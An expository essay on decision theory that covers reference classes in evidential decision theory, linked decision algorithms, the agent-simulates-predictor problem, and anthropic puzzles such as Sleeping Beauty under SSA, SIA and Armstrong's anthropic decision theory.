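Bad sorting may also explain some of EDT's best-known failures. In 2013 a participant in the same online discussions argued that a naive evidential agent goes wrong by treating itself as a random member of the population that has performed the act. Rich people throw away more expensive things than poor people, so a naive agent might throw away its belongings to learn that it was rich. But the agent would be acting on this argument, whereas the people in the statistics threw things away for other reasons.

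The chewing-gum problem has the same flaw. If everyone were a naive evidential agent who didn't know whether they had the gene, nobody would chew gum. So the correlation between chewing and the gene must come from people who decide differently, which makes it a poor guide for naive evidential agents. If these agents used only each other as evidence, chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene, and they would have no reason to abstain.

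The essay suggested that an agent compare itself only with sufficiently similar agents in sufficiently similar circumstances, but acknowledged that this was vague. In an older fix, the tickle defense, the agent first notices its craving for gum. The craving is the evidence of the gene, so once the agent knows about the craving, chewing provides no further evidence.

Critics replied with a medical case. Doctors give a powerful HIV treatment to their sickest patients, so patients who receive it may die more often than those who don't, even if it saves lives. To judge the treatment, a doctor has to compare patients who are equally ill. If the records don't show how ill each patient was, she needs methods for inferring causes. The critics thought that an agent who used these methods was no longer following EDT. A defender answered that a true evidential agent would condition on everything it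 had observed, so it would never need to pick a reference class. He conceded that it was unclear how anyone could do this.

A player in a prisoner's dilemma has the same difficulty with *p*. Suppose players' choices have matched in 65 percent of games between strangers, 80 percent of games between people in the same profession, and 70 percent of games between people who share a profession and a nationality. The player should cooperate if she uses the 80 percent figure as *p* and defect if she uses either of the others. The narrowest group is the most like her game but contains the fewest games. The figures may also become useless once players start consulting them, because the people in the records decided without using them.

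### A part in common

Soares thinks we should look for a match between people's decision algorithms rather than between whole people, a distinction he drew in comments on an essay by Carlsmith. Two people would have to be copies in matching rooms to draw the same silly picture on a whiteboard, but to make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma, they need to share only the part of them that makes that decision.

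Soares illustrates this with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, and each can safely catch a hare instead. If he and Carlsmith both recognized the game, they would do the same brief calculation and go after the stag. Soares says that neither would control the other, since the same calculation would determine both choices. He contrasts this with asking each of them to draw something that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the drawings are identical. They would probably miss the bonus, because each drawing would depend on personal details that the other lacks.

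On this account, *p* belongs to a particular decision, so the same two people can have a high *p* in one game and a low *p* in another. The account also explains how different programs can be linked. If one person checks whether 7 divides 1,331 and another checks whether 1,331 is prime, the second calculation includes the first as a step. The two people's conclusions will differ in many similar problems, but the parts of their calculations that depend on that shared step will agree.

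Soares allows that the decision-making part is larger in some people than in others. Someone undecided between CDT and its rivals may be swayed by temperament or by the last argument they heard, so a much larger part of them is involved in the choice. Two such people have less reason to expect their choices to match than two people who have settled on the same theory.

A reader of these comments objected that the decision algorithm has no clear boundary, because it isn't obvious which knowledge is part of it and which is input. This is close to Hanson's problem of separating program from data. If the algorithm contains too much of one person's knowledge, nobody else shares it, but with too little it may run out of time or memory before it reaches a decision. The best compromise is different for each group of agents.

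The reader proposed that the group's members start from their common knowledge, which is what they all know, all know that they all know, and so on. From this they could construct a new shared program, called an "adjudicator", and let it influence what each of them does. Each group would have its own adjudicator, which wouldn't be part of any one agent. It could choose a strategy the way UDT 1.1 chooses a map, and each member would apply that strategy to their own private knowledge.

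The two machines with caution levels of 6 and 7 might have common knowledge of the payoffs and of the range of possible settings, but not of each other's level. An adjudicator could select the rule "cooperate at every caution level", and the machines would no longer have to work out how their thresholds compare.

The two machines would still have to follow the rule. A machine that was sure the other would obey regardless would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Their obedience must therefore be linked, so that either both obey or neither does. Two FairBots can establish this link by proof because each can read the other's code. People usually can't, so they would need some other reason to believe that the person they are facing belongs to the group that obeys. The proposal makes it easier to say what the members of a group have in common, but it assumes that they are willing to act on it.

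### When more deduction does worse

An agent with too little computing power may miss a link, but an agent can also lose one by having too much, as happens in a problem called "agent simulates predictor".

Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, rather than simulating the agent. The agent follows UDT and is powerful enough to simulate the predictor in full.

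1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether she put the million in box B.
2. The prediction now has a probability of 1, and it keeps this probability whichever act the agent supposes.
3. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor knows enough about the agent to foresee steps 1 to 3, and leaves box B empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't complete the simulation might have recognized that a good predictor would foresee its choice, taken only box B, and received $1 million.

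The agent and the predictor don't resemble each other at all here, and the predictor never runs the agent's program, but her prediction depends on what kind of agent it is. An FDT agent whose graph puts the prediction below its decision node would take only box B, even after simulating the predictor, because surgery would make it recompute the prediction. This case is awkward for the view that ordinary inference is enough, because the agent that relies on inference is right about what the box contains, yet does worse than an agent that has been told what depends on its decision.

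In formal versions of the problem, what the agent can prove about the predictor's reasoning matters as well as its speed. In one version, the predictor searches for proofs in PA, while the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA proves only truths. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will be right about it. It concludes that taking only box B yields the million, so it does.

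The other version swaps the two systems, so the predictor uses ZFC and the agent uses PA, which can't prove that ZFC is reliable. The agent can still trace the predictor's search step by step to find out what is in box B, so it takes both boxes. The predictor proves this in advance and leaves box B empty. One commenter thought taking both boxes might be right for an agent that couldn't be sure its predictor's axioms were consistent. He was more concerned that the agent could prove that taking only box B yields nothing, but couldn't prove that it yields a million.

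*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a game with the same structure, invented by Slepnev. A human and an agent who can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, and otherwise both receive nothing. A human who knows about the simulation can write 9. The agent discovers this and writes 1, which is the best it can do. Two evenly matched players would presumably have written 5 each.

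An agent that goes through every proof up to a certain length can't avoid simulating its opponent, because tracing another program's steps is one way of proving what the program does. Someone suggested that the agent could treat the length of its own proof as relevant to its payoff, and so prefer a short proof that yields the million to a long one that yields $1,000. The formal theory under discussion had no way to do this.

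Another suggestion was to rely on repetition. An agent that expects many more rounds can learn that predictable one-boxers do well. But it has no such reason to take one box in a round it knows is the last. A predictor who sees this will leave the box empty in that round, and the same reasoning can apply to the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Demski's approach treats the results of calculation like observations. In UDT, an agent already chooses how it will respond to each thing it might see. The agent could also choose in advance how it will respond to each thing it might work out, for example "take only box B, whatever the simulation shows". A policy would then assign an act to every state of belief the agent could reach by thinking.

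Nobody has yet shown how to build this. The agent would have to choose its policy using its earliest beliefs, which in a logical inductor are close to arbitrary. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to only a limited number of sentences at any time, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be longer than any sentence it covers. The inductor therefore assigns no probability to its being in a particular state of belief. Sam Eisenstat has devised an extension that covers these longer sentences. Demski conjectures that with some further conditions it would support a version of UDT, but describes these ideas as preliminary.

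### What recent work assumes about the links

In the meantime, researchers often assume the links between choices that they need. Demski's *Understanding Trust* asks when an agent will be content to keep its own decision procedure, which requires it to trust its later choices. All these choices come from one program, so the links between them might seem to pose no problem.

The result is easy to prove for UDT 1.1. If an agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, because some policy without modifications produces the same behavior. Demski finds this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices at once, so it has no later choices to trust.

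The first version of UDT makes one choice at a time, and its proof requires a stronger assumption. Whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each act in that policy must also look at least as good as the act the agent would take. The red and green button problem violates this condition. Pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but an agent that expects to press red on its other try will think pressing green once is worse. The assumption in effect excludes cases where an agent fails to coordinate with itself.

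Another theorem replaces this with several narrower assumptions. The agent knows that its later choice will follow UDT's rule, but not which act the rule will select. It must be certain that the act that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination of acts. It must also value the unknown choice at least as highly as it would if it knew the choice. Demski compares this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move.

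Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an agent should use one model to predict both its observations and its own actions. Such an agent is uncertain about itself in the same way it is uncertain about its surroundings. If another player may be running a similar algorithm, the agent's own action is evidence about what that player will do. This can lead the two to cooperate where ordinary learning agents would not.

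This is evidential reasoning, and it doesn't settle how much an agent should suppose at a time. Researchers who extended EDT to sequences of choices found two natural versions: the agent can condition on its next act or on its whole policy. The two versions of UDT differ in much the same way.

The strength of the link depends on the agent's starting beliefs. Suppose these favor worlds with short descriptions. One program that controls both players has a shorter description than two unrelated programs, so the agent gives a shared program some extra weight before it has seen the other player act. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent will cooperate if it gives a shared program a probability of 0.6 and otherwise regards the two choices as unconnected. It will defect if that probability is 0.4. Later observations can correct either figure. But the length of a description depends on the language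 it is written in, so in a first game between strangers, the designer's choice of language could determine whether they cooperate.

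## Whether counting one's copies brings the class back

An agent may be certain that all its copies will choose as it does and still not know how many copies there are. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and makes one copy of a person on heads and two on tails. Each copy wakes in an identical room, knowing how the experiment works but not how the coin landed. How likely should a copy think tails is, given that it exists? People who answer such questions have usually needed a reference class in the anthropic sense, which is a class of observers rather than of correlated copies.

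The puzzle is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking.

### Which observer one is

Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) describes the two usual approaches. Under one, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer gives each possible world the probability an outsider would give it, then reasons as if she were a random member of her reference class in whichever world is real. If the class contains only the copies, the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

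Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were chosen at random from all the observers who might exist. Here there are three equally likely possibilities, one on heads and two on tails, so the probability of tails is 2/3.

Researchers still disagree about whether Sleeping Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 or 1/2. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) considers a version in which experimenters copy her on tails, and concludes that the answer is 1/3 because her existence is evidence for tails. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 for the original problem.

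With SSA, the answer also depends on who is in the class. Suppose it includes *N* other people who exist however the coin lands. A random member is then a copy with probability 1/(1 + *N*) on heads and 2/(2 + *N*) on tails. Finding that she is a copy therefore counts as evidence for tails, which now has a probability of

(2 + 2*N*) / (4 + 3*N*)

This is 1/2 if there are no other people, about 0.65 if there are ten, and close to 2/3 if there are very many. The coin and the copies are the same in each case.

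Both large and small classes face objections. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found that SSA has strange consequences if the class contains every intelligent observer, past, present and future. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) gives an example of a class that is too small. Alice, who is Welsh, wants to infer what proportion of people in the UK are Welsh. Her class must include at least everyone in the UK, and she gets the wrong answer if it includes only herself.

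SIA gives the same probabilities for any class that covers all the situations the observer might be in. But it favors worlds with many observers, sometimes to an extent that seems absurd.

### The price of a ticket

Dai wanted to avoid these questions. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he recalls that anthropic reasoning first led him toward updateless theories, and Sleeping Beauty is the first problem in his *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*. A UDT agent gives each world the weight it had before the coin toss, so it doesn't treat its own existence as evidence or ask which copy it is.

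Armstrong turns the puzzle into a bet in which each copy can buy a ticket for £*c* that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Whether a copy should buy one depends on whether it values the copies' total winnings or their average.

| What the agent values | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value of buying | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −*c* | 2(1 − *c*) | 1 − 3*c*/2 | £2/3 |
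| Average | −*c* | 1 − *c* | 1/2 − *c* | £1/2 |

At a price of 60p, the first agent expects to gain 10p and the second expects to lose 10p. They agree on every fact about the experiment, and neither uses a probability of being a particular copy, so under UDT their disagreement is about values rather than probability.

Beauty's bets depend on what she is trying to maximize. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) studies a Beauty who maximizes the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected winnings. Her bets before she sleeps are consistent with those she makes on waking, and nobody can sell her a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

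Both calculations in the table assume that the two copies on tails make the same choice. If each copy instead treated the other's choice as fixed, the agent that values the total would pay only up to 1/2, and the agent that values the average only up to 1/3. UDT does without one kind of reference class, but how much an agent would pay for the ticket still depends on a link between copies.

An agent that does update on its existence can also reach a price of 2/3. For agents that value the total, the highest acceptable prices are:

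| | Probability of tails is 1/2 | Probability of tails is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only its own ticket | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| Counts both copies' tickets on tails | £2/3 | £4/5 |

Armstrong observes that an evidential agent using SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent using SIA. So we can't infer an agent's probabilities or decision theory from the price it pays.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a broad range of theories about what an agent should believe about which copy it is. It proves that in at least one simple problem, none of these theories leads a causal agent to the policy that is best from the outset. A causal agent that relies on one of them therefore can't always reach the best policy without reasoning about links.

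### Identical copies that want different things

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT), which he describes as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT, starts with identical copies that know they are identical. He derives their choices from three principles.

1. An agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. A woman who values total winnings can decide before the toss that her copies will buy below 2/3.
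2. The history of a problem doesn't matter if the agents, options, consequences and probabilities are the same. Copies with no original to commit them should therefore choose as if there had been one.
3. If two problems offer the same possible combinations of linked decisions, with the same utilities for each agent, the agents should choose alike in both.

Only selfish copies need the third principle. Armstrong grants that causal theorists may object that it seems to assume evidential reasoning. He replies that even they would want other agents, including their own future copies, to follow the principle.

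Selfishness is ambiguous when the agent might not exist. The two possible copies are Beauty and Snow White. Tails creates both, and heads creates only one, with either equally likely. If both exist, a selfish Beauty doesn't care what Snow White wins. But the ticket's price also depends on how Beauty regards a world that contains only Snow White.

If she thinks of any single surviving copy as herself, she loses *c* on heads and gains 1 − *c* on tails, so she buys below 1/2. If she cares only about one particular body, heads costs her *c* only half the time, and buying is worth

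−*c*/4 + (1 − *c*)/2 = 1/2 − 3*c*/4

She then buys below 2/3. The question of who she is has become a question about what she wants.

Armstrong applies the same method to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have narrowed the options to two theories, which they consider equally likely. One implies a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who uses SIA tells them not to bother with an experiment, since the larger universe is almost certainly real. Suppose there is one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one. Under ADT, a selfish philosopher accepts only even odds, because his colleagues' winnings are worth nothing to him. One who values everyone's total welfare accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because that many philosophers would win together. He can accept those odds without being nearly certain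 that the larger universe is real.

### Links that agents make true by believing them

When agents aren't identical, Armstrong can't assume they decide alike. He defines a "linking" as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents will make it true whenever both believe it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the belief "we will make the same move" is self-confirming. If both players hold it, each compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, so both cooperate. If both instead believe "we will make opposite moves", each expects to gain by defecting, so both defect and the belief is false.

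An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximizes expected utility on that assumption. The two agents don't need to share code, but having similar code isn't enough to link their decisions. Selfish and altruistic presumptuous philosophers will bet differently even if they all believe their bets match, so their decisions aren't linked.

Armstrong's main example uses the ticket again. Each copy cares about the total raised for some cause, but also has an independent 50 percent chance of liking the ticket's color, which would make the ticket worth an extra 5p to that copy. Both copies can safely assume that they will decide alike if the price is below £2/3, where both buy, or above about 72p, where both refuse.

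Between these prices, assuming that the copies' decisions will match can make them differ. Suppose the ticket costs 68p and both copies make this assumption. A copy that likes the color expects to gain 3p by buying, while one that doesn't like it expects to lose 2p. If their tastes differ, one buys and the other refuses. If they don't assume a match, each counts only its own ticket and both refuse, so their decisions match.

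The agents here discover which links they can rely on by checking what would happen if they believed in them, which is more than a list of copies provides. But each agent must still know that the other follows ADT, and they may have several self-confirming linkings to choose from. Even the causal agents' assumption that they decide independently is one such linking. Different linkings can favor different agents, so ADT also needs an agreed way to divide the gains. Armstrong doesn't supply one, so he doesn't claim that ADT is the ideal theory for agents that differ.

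### Letting the links define the class

A participant in a later online discussion suggested using linked decisions to solve the anthropic problem itself. To decide whether to bet, an agent would first ask whose decisions are linked to its own, and those agents would be its reference class. It would then count how many of them see each possible observation and work out what the bet is worth.

Someone working on decision theory replied that the connection might go further. On his view, equally good ways of predicting an agent count equally as instances of the agent, whether they simulate its physics or reason abstractly about what it would do. A player in Newcomb's problem could then wonder whether she was the player or the prediction.

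The first participant objected that a predictor may run one simulation and use it for a million identical players, in which case each player is very unlikely to be the simulation. The participant also objected that a predictor may reason from an agent's general traits without creating anything conscious, so the player could not be a simulation.

The first objection fails, at least for players who care about everyone's winnings. With a million players and one simulation, a player's chance of being the simulation is about one in a million. But if she is the simulation, taking only box B puts $1,000,000 in every player's box, for a total of a trillion dollars. The expected gain from taking only box B is therefore about $1,000,000, compared with the $1,000 she gains by taking both boxes if she is real.

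The second objection is better. Even if a prediction depends on someone's choice, it doesn't follow that she could be the prediction. The objector's opponent was willing to merge the two ideas, mainly because a theory with one notion of an instance is simpler than one that also needs a separate test for consciousness. The objector preferred to leave the test open so that people with different views about consciousness could use the same theory. An agent deciding what to do can leave it open too, since it needs to know only what depends on its choice.

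If links define the class, the agent has to find them first, and the class is only a name for what it found.

Another participant did try to define the class in advance. His rule put two agents in the same class if their goals never conflicted, or if they certainly had a common ancestor, such as a person both were copied from. If two agents each shared a class with a third, they also shared one with each other. Agents in different classes had to treat each other as players in a game. He admitted that the rule suits only simplified problems, because it gives no sensible answer for two agents who are 99 percent likely to have a common ancestor.

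### The case for updating

The £4/5 in the corner of the earlier table is for an evidential agent that uses SIA. This agent thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and also counts both copies' winnings, which critics call double counting. It buys at 75p, although anyone who valued the copies' total winnings and considered the policy of buying at that price before the toss would expect to lose 12.5p.

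The philosopher Rachael Briggs showed in 2010 how to exploit an agent like this. Before Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep, she can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The first bet looks good at even odds. On waking, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win the second bet twice if the coin landed tails, so she values it at

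1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 ≈ $1.67

She takes every bet and loses $2 however the coin lands.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, defends Beauty in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. If she can commit in advance on Sunday, she will see the trap and commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she has a real decision to make on waking and real reasons to think tails is likely. He sees no reason for her to choose as though she were still in Sunday's position.

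He also thinks it strange to choose beliefs for the bets they produce. Someone unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT would have to adjust how much she learned from her existence to match her confidence in each theory. Her beliefs about the coin would also depend on whether she was selfish. He thinks SIA and SSA should be judged on their merits as accounts of evidence.

His strongest argument is that agents who don't update are safe only if the agents in exactly their situation are the same ones who act as they do, and only if they care about those agents' payoffs as much as their own. He illustrates this with ten people in a room. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone with a jacket can accept a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails.

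Before the toss, a person who plans to accept has a 1/20 chance of winning $5 and a 1/2 chance of losing $1, so she expects to lose 25 cents. Once she has a jacket, her view of the deal depends on how she reasons:

- If she doesn't update and counts only her own payoff, she expects to gain $2 and accepts.
- If she doesn't update but thinks all ten would act together and cares about them equally, she compares a gain of $5 with a loss of $10 and refuses.
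- If she updates, she gives heads a probability of 1/11. She expects to lose about 45 cents and refuses, even if she ignores everyone else.

Refusing to update therefore works only if something else makes up for the missing evidence, as the links between agents and the value placed on their payoffs do in UDT. An agent that is selfish, or only weakly linked to the others, can't assume it will do well by ignoring the fact that it has a jacket.

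Dai objected in the comments that agents who foresee such conflicts would change themselves to stop updating. Almost all later agents would then be updateless, and Dai thought it would be odd if the correct way to reason were one that hardly any of them used. DiGiovanni answered that their predecessors' decisions would bind those agents, but that no predecessor had bound him.

### Whether an agent is its algorithm

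This disagreement rests on another about what an agent is. Defenders of UDT often regard an agent as an algorithm that may run in many places, so all the copies are the same agent. DiGiovanni regards himself as a particular physical thing that makes decisions. His deliberation may be good evidence about what similar things will do, but he sees no reason to think he *is* those other things.

One argument against DiGiovanni starts from the premise that the universe is infinite. A human body can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, so somewhere there are exact copies of every person, and no one can single out one of them as the real one. DiGiovanni replies that a copy of him is not him, and that the argument assumes the view it is supposed to support.

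A more practical argument for the algorithmic view is that it can define the consequences of an act. If an AI knows that its source code is S, the consequences can be whatever follows logically from "S returns this act". It is harder to say what follows from a physical object doing something when nobody could know the object's exact state. But people don't know their source code either, so the definition doesn't help them. DiGiovanni accepts a somewhat vague meaning of "decision" and asks what he should expect if his brain goes through the process he calls deciding.

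The two views often give the same advice. In the twin's dilemma, for example, an evidential agent cooperates without having to think that it and its twin are the same agent. The views differ when the other instances exist only in worlds that the agent knows aren't real. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the agent can see the million and knows that taking both boxes would gain it $1,000. Someone who identifies with an algorithm can say that the algorithm's output also determined what the predictor put in the boxes. DiGiovanni thinks this relies on a substantial claim about what he is, which he doesn't accept.

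### Where the class went

For some agents, the anthropic class survives as part of what they value. Suppose an agent values average welfare among its copies and Ω other people who exist however the coin lands. If the copies buy tickets, the average falls by *c*/(1 + Ω) on heads and rises by 2(1 − *c*)/(2 + Ω) on tails. The highest price worth paying is

(2 + 2Ω) / (4 + 3Ω)

This equals the probability of tails under SSA when the reference class contains the same number of other people. Armstrong noticed that the two problems behave alike. Choosing whom to average over is as hard to justify as choosing whom to count as a fellow observer, and it has the same effect on the bet. But an agent that values the total will pay up to 2/3 however many other people there are, so the choice doesn't affect its bet.

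Knowing which agents' choices are linked doesn't settle how to value their payoffs. Suppose an event with a probability of 1/4 creates eight clones of someone. The original and any clones, whose choices are all linked, must each choose between a dollar if the event happened and a dollar if it didn't. If they value the total payoff, the first option is worth $2.25 and the second $0.75. If they value the average, the first is worth only $0.25 and the second is still worth $0.75.

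The links themselves need not come from a class. Let *d* be how much more likely the other copy is to buy a ticket if this one does. An agent that values the total and doesn't update should then buy below

(1 + *d*) / (2 + *d*)

The price is about 67p for exact copies, 60p if *d* is 1/2, and 50p if the copies' choices are unconnected. An agent that can work out *d* doesn't have to decide whether the other copy belongs to its reference class. Armstrong's identical agents know from the start that *d* is 1, and his theory doesn't cover links that are likely but not certain.
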